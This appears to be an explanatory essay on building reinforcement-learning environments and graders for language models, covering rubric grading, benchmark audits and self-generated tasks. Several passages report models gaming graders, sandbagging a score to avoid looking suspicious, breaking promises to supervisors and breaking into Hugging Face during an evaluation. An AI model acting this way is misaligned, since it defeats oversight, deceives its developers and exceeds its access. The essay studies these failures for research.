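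Reinforcement learning needs many rollouts from the same starting state, often at the same time. Wang and colleagues give each session its own data, so orders placed in one rollout don't appear in another. They can also turn one imitation email program into many tasks by loading an empty inbox, a discussion about a deadline or a large backlog.

When a task uses several applications, their data has to agree. *The Era by Eon Benchmark* (2026) describes 66 simulated business products that all derive their data from the same fictional company. For example, a sales call appears as a transcript in the simulated Gong, which records calls, and as an entry under the same customer in the simulated Salesforce, which tracks sales.

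A grader that checks only the final state can miss damage along the way. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their grader can't distinguish a clean edit from a destructive series of actions that ends in the same state. *MobileGym* (2026), a simulated phone, partly solves this by comparing all of the data before and after the attempt and reporting every change that the task didn't call for. It would detect that the model had cancelled someone else's order, unless the model had then restored it.

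Bugs in the copy are a more basic problem. A laboratory researcher told Barber and Denain that many builders "vibe code a buggy website", meaning they let an AI write it without checking the result properly, and that such environments are useless. A bug that makes every attempt fail only wastes computing time, but a bug that rewards the wrong behaviour can teach the model a bad habit. Suppose the shop's address form fails to save when the model presses the button, but saves when the model goes back a page. Rollouts that use the form correctly fail, while the few that go back succeed. GRPO compares the two and strengthens the habit of going back, which in a real shop might lose the order.

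Wang and colleagues look for such bugs by having one agent write a plan of the application from research and screenshots, a second build it, and a third try every button and report differences from the plan. The copies still lack login procedures, slow connections and rare server failures, so a model trained on them can't learn to handle these.

### Professional work graded against a rubric

Experts write rubrics for tasks such as building a financial model or drafting a legal memo, because a database record can't show whether the work is good. A rubric lists the criteria a good answer should meet, and a language model checks the answer against each one.

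Useful grading criteria are narrow. For *PRBench*, a set of 1,100 questions in law and finance, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) told their experts to cover one point per criterion, avoid overlaps, and include all the information a grader would need. Each criterion also had to be one that most readers would judge the same way. The experts gave each one a weight between −10 and 10, with negative weights for faults such as discussing an irrelevant section of the tax code. A second expert reviewed each rubric, and an independent expert then agreed with 93.9% of the criteria.

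BankerToolBench, which tests the work of junior investment bankers, has much longer rubrics. Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026), in *BankerToolBench*, report an average of 150 criteria per task, weighted 1, 3, 5 or 10. If $p_i$ is 1 when the work meets criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_i$ is the weight, then

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\sum_i w_i\, p_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

This kind of partial credit is useful in training because two imperfect rollouts can get different scores. But it can hide a fatal mistake. If the weights add up to 520, work that fails one critical criterion and meets all the others still scores 98. Lau and colleagues say that even work scoring above 95 may be unfit to send to a client.

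Mercor, which supplies experts to AI laboratories, instead gave each task in its APEX-Agents benchmark a rubric of only one to ten criteria, all of which the work must meet. Experts also wrote a model answer for every task and graded it against the rubric to check whether the rubric accepts good work (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026, *APEX-Agents*).

The grading model needs a test of its own. Researchers compare its verdicts with those of human experts, often using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

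$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often the two graders agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. A grader that always answered "not met" would be right on 72% of the verdicts in APEX-Agents' test set, but its kappa would be zero.

| Benchmark | Model grader against experts | Experts against each other |
|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | 98.5% agreement, κ about 0.96 | – |
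| BankerToolBench | 88.2% agreement, κ = 0.76 | 84.6% agreement, κ = 0.69 to 0.82 |
| PRBench | κ about 0.60 for the best graders | κ = 0.59 |

(The kappa for APEX-Agents is calculated from counts given by Vidgen and colleagues.) The model graders agree with experts about as well as experts agree with one another, which isn't always very well. Agreement is probably higher on APEX-Agents because many of its criteria concern a single fact or number. Errors also matter more when the work has to meet every criterion. At 98.5% accuracy, a grader gets all four criteria of a typical APEX-Agents task right about 94% of the time. With 150 criteria, it would nearly always make some mistakes, though most would have little effect on a weighted score.

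Agreement between two model graders is less reassuring. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), rewriting unclear criteria made model graders agree more with each other but no more with people. *Autorubric* (2026) compared two model graders on research reports from three systems. The graders agreed least about the best system (κ = 0.40) and most about the worst (κ = 0.65). If graders also agree less about better outputs during training, the reward becomes noisier as the model improves.

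### Checks on a finished task

The most direct check is for someone who didn't write a task to solve it using only what the model would see. Vidgen and colleagues did this for 96 tasks and found minor problems in 10% of them, such as errors in the instruction or the rubric. They then corrected similar problems in the rest of the benchmark.

A blind solve is most useful when no model ever succeeds at a task. Anthropic advises builders to suspect the task in such cases, but *ProbeAgent* (2026) describes nine environments that every tested agent failed even though they were possible to solve, since their graders all accepted the reference solution. However, the person who writes a reference solution may know things that the instruction leaves out, so only a blind solve can show that the instruction is sufficient.

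Builders also need to run the tests repeatedly, because some tests pass or fail at random. If a test fails at random with probability $f$, the chance that it passes all of $n$ runs and so escapes notice is

$$(1-f)^n$$

A test that fails at random 5% of the time has an 86% chance of passing all three runs used for SWE-rebench V2 and going undetected. The chance falls to 60% with ten runs, as in *SWE-sweep* (2026), and to 8% with the 50 runs used by Golubev and colleagues. If a task has 20 tests and each fails at random only 1% of the time, a correct solution still fails 18% of the time.

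Even repeated runs can mislead, because a test's failure rate may change with the load on the machines. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) reports an extreme case in Consul, a networking program. Three runs in a bad period identified 225 unstable tests, while ten runs in a calmer one identified only 120. About 96% of the cases in which a change seemed to break Consul were false alarms. Container failures can also look like model failures, so *INTELLECT-3* (2025) leaves the affected rollouts out of training.

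Builders then search for leaked answers. *Gym-Anything* (2026) describes a task in which the model had to count certain requests in a record of network traffic. The instruction gave "19" as an example answer, and 19 was also the correct answer. When Badertdinov and colleagues had a model write instructions from pull requests, 23% of 509 sampled instructions revealed some detail of the solution, though only 2.4% revealed the solution explicitly. A repository's history can also contain the later commit with the fix. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro after some models copied fixes from repository histories.

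People find some leaks only by reading successful rollouts. *ScienceIDE* (2026), a collection of scientific programming tasks, ran in containers that its builders thought were offline. When they read the rollouts, they found that 455 commands in 5,314 attempts had tried to reach the original source. At least 21 fetched something, and 13 of those attempts counted as solved. Setup scripts had turned network access back on, although the task files still listed it as off.

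### How many published tasks are broken

Several audits in 2026 found that faults are common even in widely used benchmarks. Each audit defined "broken" differently, so the percentages aren't directly comparable.

OpenAI carried out two of the most thorough reviews of benchmark tasks. Before it published SWE-bench Verified in 2024, three experts reviewed each of the 500 tasks. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a second review, in which at least six engineers examined each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of them. These were the hardest tasks, but the flawed ones still make up at least 16% of the whole benchmark.

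The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required a particular implementation. For example, one test for the code checker pylint imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the instruction never mentioned, so a correct solution that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that the instruction left out. One task for the mathematics library SymPy described a single bug, but the tests checked all three bugs fixed in the original pull request. Running the reference fix can't reveal either fault, because the developers' own fix has the right names and covers all three bugs.

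OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of 731 tasks. AI agents and a researcher confirmed that 200 of those were broken, and engineers identified 249 broken tasks in a separate review. The engineers were more than twice as likely to object that the tests covered too little, which could let incomplete solutions pass.

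| Audit | What it examined | Share with faults |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, SWE-bench Verified | 138 hard tasks | At least 59.4%, serious |
| OpenAI, SWE-Bench Pro | 731 tasks | 27.4% or 34.1%, broken |
| *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) | 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks | 25.7%, major |
| *ProbeAgent* | 20 generated environments | 30%, wrong answer or unclear format |

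The large audit of 168 benchmarks used AI to read the tasks without running them, so its figures are rougher. It found major faults in 13.2% of mathematics tasks and 14.1% of coding tasks, but in 38.4% of professional tasks and 41.5% of medical ones. The higher rates are a problem for laboratories that want to expand beyond mathematics and code. *ProbeAgent*'s sample is so small that the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%.

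Models can pass some broken tasks. The best models passed 80.3% of SWE-Bench Pro, so if 30% of it is broken, they must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of those tasks have tests that are too lenient, and models may also remember the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning included details from the release notes of a later version. In training, such a task would reward the model for remembering or guessing hidden requirements.

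Most of these audits cover benchmarks. Training sets are probably no better on average, since they are larger and people check them less. Golubev and colleagues discarded a large share of SWE-rebench, partly because of faults, which supports this. Tasks can also deteriorate after an audit. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), about the upkeep of Terminal-Bench, warns that a task that relies on a live online service can become harder or easier over time.

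### Why careful work is hard to scale

One founder told Barber and Denain that experts are harder to manage than to find. A researcher at a newer AI laboratory said that few people can oversee the work well, which involves keeping contractors motivated and making sure they aren't secretly having a language model write the tasks. Protecting a grader against cheating also takes many rounds of revision.

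Good supervisors may be scarce because the job combines several skills. According to the interviewees, people who write tasks need knowledge of the profession and long experience with prompting models more than expertise in machine learning. Kourabi and Patel describe software engineers building the environment while doctors, lawyers or financiers design the tasks and write the expected solutions. Someone then has to make sure that the tasks and solutions fit the environment.

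Building tasks takes many people. Lau and colleagues worked with 502 current and former bankers to produce 100 tasks, and contributors had to pass an assessment and complete training before writing any. Mercor used 256 experts for 480 tasks. Checking also takes many people. OpenAI's audit of 138 tasks needed at least 828 individual reviews.

Barber and Denain rely on selected remarks from 18 people and don't say how many shared each view. Sellers of environments also have a reason to present quality as rare and difficult. But the laboratory researcher, who doesn't sell environments, described the same problem, and the audits show that even well-funded projects with expert reviewers miss many faults.

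### Which choices rest on experiments

Experiments support some of these practices. Ye and colleagues' comparison of filtered and unfiltered coding tasks is still the most direct evidence that checking is worthwhile. For imitation applications, Wang and colleagues cite an experiment with a system called ZeroGUI, in which a model that judged success from screenshots marked too many failed attempts as successes and made training unstable. This result supports reading the database to judge success instead.

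*ResearchRubrics* (2025) reports that agreement between people and model graders rose by about 20 percentage points when graders used a rubric with two levels, pass and fail, instead of three. Part of that gain is due to chance, because graders who guess at random agree more often when they have fewer options. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) cites a gap of about 27 points in accuracy between human-written and model-written rubrics applied by the same grader. The weights given to rubric items may matter less. In *RUBAS* (2026), which trained agents to behave safely, one fixed set of weights worked about as well as weights that a model chose for each task.

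The evidence for filtering out unclear bug reports is weaker. A single model judge, using the instructions Badertdinov and colleagues chose, caught only about 10% of the reports that human reviewers had called unclear. Their pipeline uses three judges and rejects a report if any of them flags it, which should catch more. They also labelled tasks that appeared faulty. Google's Gemini 3 Flash solved 4% of these within three tries, compared with 34% of tasks of similar size that seemed sound. The researchers didn't test whether removing the labelled tasks improves training.

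Fu and colleagues compared their own collection with SWE-rebench by training two models on successful attempts from each. The smaller model scored 62.4% on SWE-bench Verified with their collection and 50.2% with SWE-rebench. The larger model's scores were closer, at 66.0% and 63.4%. Their collection was also bigger and drew on more projects, so better construction may not explain the difference.

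Other choices rest on judgment. Nobody seems to have tested whether 150 criteria train a model better than four, or how faithful a copied application needs to be. In *Your Tasks Are Not Grounded in Economic Reality*, Auriel recommends choosing tasks from well-paid work, which is sensible commercial advice but offers little information about what a model learns from them. The data company Surge AI trained an open model, GLM 4.6, in a simulated customer-support organisation it had built, and the model's pass rate on new tasks there rose from 25.4% to 36.8%. In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026), Surge AI says it believes the training carried over to other work because of the variety of tasks, the expert rubrics and the realistic workflows. To find out which of these features mattered, it would have to remove them one at a time, as Park and colleagues did with their robots.

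## What happens when the grader rewards the wrong thing

A grader can reject good work, like the pylint test that required a function name that wasn't in the instruction. It can also accept bad work, like a test suite that covers too little to detect a half-finished repair. Auditors count both as faults, but the two errors affect training very differently.

A grader that rejects correct work mostly wastes rollouts. Suppose a model solves a task in 2% of its rollouts, and the grader rejects half of those solutions at random. The pass rate falls to 1%, and the chance that a group of eight rollouts contains a rewarded solution falls from 15% to 8%. The lab needs almost twice as many rollouts to learn the same amount, but correct work still gets a higher reward than wrong work on average. Systematic rejection is worse. If two rollouts in a group of eight are correct but only one uses the function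 name that the test requires, that one gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other gets −0.38, the same as the failures. Over many such tasks, the model learns to guess what hidden tests require.

### Why a small leak matters on a hard task

Suppose the grader accepts every real solution but also rewards another 4% of rollouts, which exploit it without solving the task. It then rewards 6% of rollouts, and two thirds of those are exploits. GRPO computes advantages from the reward alone, so in a group of eight with one solution and one exploit, both get an advantage of +1.73. At these rates, 39% of groups contain at least one rewarded rollout, and in 62% of those groups every rewarded rollout is an exploit.

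Cheng and colleagues describe an idealised limit in which training scales up the rewarded strategies in proportion to their old probabilities. In that limit, the pass rate would climb from 6% to 100%, but the share of real solutions would climb from 2% to only 33%. The training curve would look perfect even though the model cheated on two-thirds of its attempts. More training on the task couldn't correct this, because every rollout would get the same reward and every advantage would be zero.

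How much a leak matters depends on how hard the task is. If the model truly solves a share $p$ of its rollouts, and the grader accepts a share $a$ of the failures, then the share of rewarded rollouts that don't deserve it is

$$\frac{(1-p)\,a}{p + (1-p)\,a}$$

For a grader that wrongly accepts 4% of failures, this gives:

| Rollouts that truly solve the task | Rewarded rollouts that do not |
|---|---|
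| 2% | 66% |
| 10% | 26% |
| 25% | 11% |
| 50% | 4% |

The same grader can be fairly safe on a task the model solves half the time and very unreliable on one it rarely solves. This is a problem for laboratories because they have to move to harder tasks as models improve. Even the easier tasks may become unsafe, because a model that finds an exploit can learn to use it more often.

The two kinds of fault are most harmful together. A task whose tests reject every honest solution is useless when nothing passes, but when cheating can pass the tests, the task rewards only cheating.

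### How often models exploit their graders

Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of a task, even though models had come to reward-hack less over the previous year. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* says that current systems routinely write special cases for known tests, train on test data or play down problems in their work to score well.

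The available rates vary widely with the setting. In *ScienceIDE*, only about 0.2% of all attempts fetched original material and counted as solved. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher figures for two checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) of OpenAI's o3 from before its safety training. On tests designed to reveal an interest in the grader, the checkpoints took final actions aimed at it in 39–42% of transcripts. They also searched for the grader or read its code in up to a third of samples. Because these tests tempted the model to target the grader, the figures don't measure how often o3 cheated successfully in ordinary training.

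A reviewer who looks only for implausibly high scores can also miss some exploits. Højmark and colleagues describe a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

### What the defences achieve

To reduce cheating, developers can hide the tests, block the environment's access to places where answers might be found, use several graders, and read the rollouts. There is little public evidence of how much each defence helps, and much of it consists of cases where a defence failed.

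Hidden tests stop a model from writing code that recognises the test inputs. They are less secure if the model can submit work repeatedly and learn from the responses. Højmark and colleagues report that METR found OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test suite. METR detected more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

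Isolation has to cover the grader's files and the repository's history as well as the internet. It can also fail unnoticed. *ScienceIDE* discovered its leak only by reading the rollouts, which is probably the best public argument for reading them.

Reviewing transcripts also has limits, because a model can act on its beliefs about a grader without writing them down. The o3 checkpoints discussed their graders openly in 30–32% of transcripts. Anthropic used a monitor that reads a model's internal activity instead of its words, and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never brought it up. Grader awareness isn't itself cheating, but a reviewer who reads only the text can't detect it when the model doesn't mention it.

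A second grader can help a lot if its weaknesses differ from the first's. In the example above, suppose it catches 24 of every 25 exploits that the first misses, and wrongly rejects 5% of real solutions. The share of rewarded rollouts that are exploits then falls from 67% to about 8%. But two language models may well accept the same exploits, and then the second adds little.

The evidence is better on how the grader makes its judgment. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. They first scored each investigation separately, either by how concerning its findings were or with a pass-or-fail reward on models with a planted behaviour. The auditor exploited both rewards by manufacturing alarming findings or announcing conclusions it hadn't established.

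Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model, and this method proved more robust. They also had to include models with nothing to find, because without them the auditor raised too many false alarms. When such models made up half of each batch, audit quality reached 72.7, against 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6, and the score for avoiding false alarms held at 99.6. The improvement came partly from changing the grader and partly from adding tasks on which the old exploit would lose.

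### How cheating spreads beyond the flawed task

Training reinforces whatever rewarded rollouts have in common, whether or not it earned the reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the average level of a trait $s$ changes under selection by

$$\Delta \bar{s} = \frac{\text{Cov}(w, s)}{\bar{w}}$$

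where $w$ is fitness, here the reward, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the two tend to be high together. For the task with 2% solutions and 4% exploits, let $s$ be 1 for an exploit and 0 otherwise. The covariance is 0.04 − 0.04 × 0.06 = 0.0376. Dividing by the average reward, 0.06, gives a rise of 63 percentage points. If the model learned to imitate only its rewarded rollouts, exploits would therefore go from 4% to 67% in one step.

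The same calculation works for a trait that has no effect on the reward. If exploits tend to come with reasoning such as "the user won't notice", that reasoning spreads with them. In the paper's simulations, traits correlated with reward became more common, and the equation closely matched the increase. A trait that was absent at the start couldn't spread.

A model that learns to cheat in training can also start to misbehave in other ways. Højmark and colleagues cite work by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) as evidence that training on overt reward hacking makes models misbehave on prompts unlike those they trained on. Their explanation is that the model comes to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task. The effect is called emergent misalignment because nobody trained the model on the other misbehaviour.

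One remedy, inoculation prompting, changes the training instructions to permit the exploit. A model that uses the exploit is then doing something its instructions allow, so the reward no longer teaches it to disobey them. Højmark and colleagues call the remedy partial, and cite later work by Dubiński and colleagues (2026) in which it could still lead to undesirable generalisation. Inoculation prompting also doesn't fix the task, since the grader still rewards the exploit as much as a real solution.

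### Whether varied training favours seeking reward as such

Reward hacking is a kind of action, whereas *reward-seeking* is a way of choosing actions. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, defines a reward-seeker as a model that reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts accordingly. A game-playing agent that drove a boat in circles to collect points was reward hacking but not reward-seeking, because it had no concept of a grader. A coding model that refrains from faking a test result only because a grader might catch it is reward-seeking, even though it behaves as the developers wanted.

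*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to explain why varied training might produce reward-seekers. In some rollouts, the model reasons about the reward. In the rest, it relies on habits that work in that particular environment. If it seeks reward with probability $q$, its expected reward is

$$R = q\,S + (1-q)\,L$$

where $S$ is its average reward when it seeks reward and $L$ is its average reward when it relies on local habits. Training raises $q$ when $S$ is larger than $L$. Both skills improve with practice, and each gets practice only when the model uses it. With a single environment, reward-seeking can win if it starts out more effective and local habits improve slowly, or if it improves so fast that it overtakes them. Otherwise local habits win, because reward-seeking is rare at first and gets little practice.

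More environments change this if practice in one helps in others. Suppose that each environment passes on a fraction $c$ of its improvement to every other. With $N$ environments, a skill then improves

$$1 + (N-1)\,c$$

times as fast as it would with one. Knowing which button a particular imitation shop checks is no use elsewhere, so $c$ is close to 0 for that habit. Asking what the grader is likely to check could be useful almost anywhere. If $c$ were 0.5 for reward-seeking, 100 environments would speed it up about 50 times and leave the local habit where it was. In the simulations, the rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more environments it needed to win, and the relationship was close to a straight line when both were plotted on logarithmic scales.

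The post calls its assumptions unrealistic. For example, it assumes that the skill a model gains through ordinary habits doesn't help it when it seeks reward, although in reality much of that skill would be shared. One commenter objected that thinking about the grader should take effort, which may not be worthwhile if success depends mostly on skill at the particular task. They also noted that arithmetic is useful in many environments but isn't reward-seeking. Training on varied environments should favour any skill that transfers, including the general abilities that developers want. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that the assumptions that make reward-seeking plausible also make several related motives plausible, so a model could end up with one of those instead.

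### What Højmark and colleagues measured

A reward-seeker and an honest model behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set, graders rewarded list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and users preferred ordinary loops. In the other set, the preferences were reversed. The measure is

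$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}(\text{grader prefers it, users don't}) - \text{rate}(\text{users prefer it, grader doesn't})$$

where "rate" is how often the copy writes comprehensions. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The documents need to set the two against each other because a helpful model that knew only the grader's preference might assume that users shared it.

The researchers checked the method on three models they had trained to please a known party. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time. But on three other tests, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on average. The researchers attribute this partly to the original model, which already favoured the grader.

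They then applied the method to four checkpoints of o3. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader's influence grew during training, while the model's preferences among users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on two of the four main tests and uncertain on the other two.

The same method can test honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a tool it needs to finish the job. The table shows how often it broke the promise. In each case, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded.

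| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Believing that dishonesty pays didn't make the late checkpoint more dishonest, since it had broken its promise about as often before it read any documents. It became much more honest when it believed that honesty pays, but this is reassuring only if the model always expects a grader to check.

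The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests. The grader gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5, in which the training had produced a weaker tendency to cheat. These gaps concern a choice between two harmless coding styles, so training the models to cheat on tests also changed behaviour unrelated to cheating.

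*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same researchers, describes a simple case of reward-seeking that involved no invented documents. A late o3 checkpoint answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number but stray data in the prompt mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones.

### What remains a prediction

The o3 results come from earlier and later points in one training run. They suggest that more reinforcement learning increased reward-seeking. The researchers didn't vary the number of environments, so the results don't show whether more *varied* training has the same effect.

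*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and didn't find the same effect. This was one person's project during a training course, and Olmo 3 probably had much less reinforcement learning than o3. Still, the result counts against the idea that any use of RLVR makes a model noticeably reward-seeking.

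Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a general method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The researchers checked the method's accounting on several training pipelines and models. The framework also predicts that, for the same total computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. This agrees with *Physics of RL*, but agreement between two mathematical models is weaker evidence than an experiment that varies the diversity of the training set and measures the result.

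Meinke thinks reward-seeking is already common among current models. His main example is a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He argues that training surely never rewarded breaking into Hugging Face, so the break-in must have come from a general pursuit of high scores. METR's investigation fits this, since it found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. But the incident can't show whether the agents pursued high scores because of the variety of their training, the quantity of it, or leaky graders.

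If the prediction is right, adding tasks won't fix the problem, even if their graders are sound. Developers normally correct a model that has learned the wrong goal by adding cases where pursuing that goal leads to a low score. Højmark and colleagues point out that this may fail with a competent reward-seeker, which works out what each new grader rewards and scores well on the new cases too.

### Why counting tasks overstates the supply

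Suppose a laboratory has 900 sound tasks, each of which its model solves in 2% of rollouts. It buys 100 more that are equally hard, but their graders have flaws that the model exploits in 20% of rollouts. With one rollout for each of the 1,000 tasks, the laboratory can expect 20 real solutions and 20 exploits. The purchase has increased the number of tasks and real solutions by 11%, but half of the rewarded rollouts now reinforce cheating. The laboratory might well have got a more useful model by training on only the original 900.

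Filtering by pass rate can make this worse. Some of Barber and Denain's interviewees want tasks that a model passes at least 2–3% of the time. A sound task that the model solves in 0.5% of rollouts would be rejected. If the same task had a leak that another 4% of rollouts exploited, its pass rate would be 4.5% and the filter would keep it, even though about 89% of its rewards would go to exploits. A developer who looks only at pass rates will tend to discard hard tasks with good graders in favor of ones with exploitable graders.

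The size of the loss from graders that accept bad work is unknown. Ye and colleagues compared filtered and unfiltered coding tasks and found that a larger pool can be less useful than a smaller one. But their filters removed several kinds of fault at once, so the comparison can't show how much of the damage those graders caused.

A grader can also become unsound without changing. A more capable model may find a weakness that last year's model could not, just as tasks that were once hard become too easy. A laboratory may therefore have to repeat some of its checks against reward hacking for each new model, and the number of tasks it owns is a poor guide to how many it can safely use.

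## Whether AI systems or real-world use can end the shortage of tasks

Laboratories would be less likely to outgrow their tasks if AI systems could keep making new ones. The computer scientist Jeff Clune argued for this in *AI-GAs* (2019), before language models could write useful programs. He observed that machine learning keeps replacing hand-made parts with learned ones. For example, computer-vision researchers used to design edge detectors by hand, but since about 2012 they have let networks learn their own. Clune expected the same to happen with learning environments, though he thought this would be the hardest step.

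Clune's main evidence was evolution, a simple process that eventually produced the human mind. It generated both problems and solutions, because each new species created opportunities for others. This shows that the idea can work but, for the reason Ngo gave, not that it often does. Nor does it show that the idea can work with little computation, and Clune accepted that evolution had needed an unfathomable amount.

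Clune didn't think developers could simply reward environments for making learners more intelligent. An IQ test gives no signal until the learner can answer some of the questions, so it would be useless for breeding cleverer bacteria. Pursuing a higher score can also lead to a dead end. Rewarding engineers for heating food faster, for example, wouldn't have produced the microwave oven, which came out of radar research. He preferred a process that keeps generating varied problems and their solutions, in the hope that some would turn out to be steps towards general intelligence.

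### Obstacle courses that change with the walkers

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, built a small version of this process, with Clune as a senior author. Their algorithm, POET, generates obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers. A few numbers describe each course, such as the width of its gaps and the height of its stumps. POET begins with flat ground and one walker, then repeats three steps:

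1. It makes random changes to copies of courses on which walkers already do well. It keeps a new course only if a walker scores between 50 and 300 there, so that the course is neither hopeless nor trivial (230 counts as solving it), and it gives priority to unfamiliar courses.
2. It trains each walker on its own course.
3. It tries walkers on one another's courses, and replaces any walker that a newcomer beats.

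Moving walkers between courses helped POET a lot. One walker learned to cross flat ground in a kneeling position and stopped improving. A copy of it, on a new course with stumps, had to learn to stand up and jump. After POET moved that copy back to flat ground, the copy eventually scored 349, while the kneeling walker reached only 309 with the same amount of computation. Without such moves, POET solved none of the courses in its hardest class.

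Training from scratch on a hard course mostly failed. On three courses that POET's walkers had solved, the best scores from five direct attempts at each were 18, 40 and 14. Training on a planned series of gradually harder courses also fell short on the harder targets. But the researchers drew all of these targets from courses that POET had solved, which favours POET. The results don't show that it could solve a course someone else had chosen.

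POET could also vary only a few features of one kind of obstacle course, so, as Clune pointed out, it could never have produced a door or a game of chess. A follow-up, *Enhanced POET* (2020), said the original still had trouble balancing creativity with optimisation.

### Why regret avoids impossible tasks

POET finds suitable courses by generating up to 512 candidates at a time and rejecting most of them. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, instead trained a designer to lay out mazes. The obvious way to get hard mazes is to reward the designer when the learner fails, but then it learns to wall off the goal. Their method, PAIRED, adds a second learner and rewards the designer for *regret*, which is the best known return minus the learner's return (the return is the total reward from one attempt):

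$$\text{regret} = \max_j U(\text{second learner, attempt } j) - \underset{i}{\text{mean}}\; U(\text{learner, attempt } i)$$

Some invented numbers show the difference:

| Maze | Best known return | Learner's average return | Reward for making the learner fail | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 1.0 | 0.95 | −0.95 | 0.05 |
| Winding corridor | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.7 |
| Goal walled in | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

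A designer rewarded for the learner's failure chooses the walled-in goal, because 0 is the highest number in its column. If the designer instead maximises regret, it chooses the winding corridor, which the second learner has shown can be solved. Once the first learner masters the corridor, its regret falls to nearly zero and the designer has to find a harder task.

Dennis and colleagues tested the learners on mazes that people had designed to be difficult. PAIRED's learner solved Labyrinth in 40% of trials and Maze in 18%. A learner trained against a purely adversarial designer solved them in 10% and 0% of trials, and one trained on random layouts solved neither.

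PAIRED can't distinguish an impossible task from one that is merely too hard for now, because regret depends on the best *known* return. If neither learner can solve a maze, its regret is zero even when a solution exists. Developers who filter tasks by pass rate have the same problem.

### Language models that write their own puzzles

A language model can write environments as code, which allows a much wider range of environments than POET could express. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one model invent short Python puzzles and learn to solve them through reinforcement learning. The only example they supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged.

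Each puzzle consists of a program, an input and the resulting output. The solver has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples. Python runs each proposed program twice to check that it works and gives the same result both times, and a filter blocks packages that could do damage. Because Python computes the answer, the model can pose a puzzle that it couldn't reliably solve itself.

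If the solver succeeds in a share $s$ of its attempts, the proposer earns

$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1-s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The formula gives the highest reward to the hardest puzzles that the model can still sometimes solve, although Zhao and colleagues say it rewards moderate difficulty most. A puzzle that the model solves once in eight attempts earns 0.875, compared with 0.5 for one that it solves half the time.

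They report that their best model beat the best earlier model trained on human-selected problems by 1.8 points, averaged over coding and mathematics. However, the two began from different versions of Qwen2.5-7B. Comparing models with the same starting point gives a more mixed result:

| Starting model | Before training | Best result with human-selected problems | Absolute Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
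| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 40.2 | 44.3 | 50.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 20.5 | 19.2 |

The self-made puzzles were clearly better only for the model that already specialised in code. In the other two cases, they still produced most of the gain without anyone collecting problems. The gain also grew with model size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion.

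### A designer that trains alongside the learner

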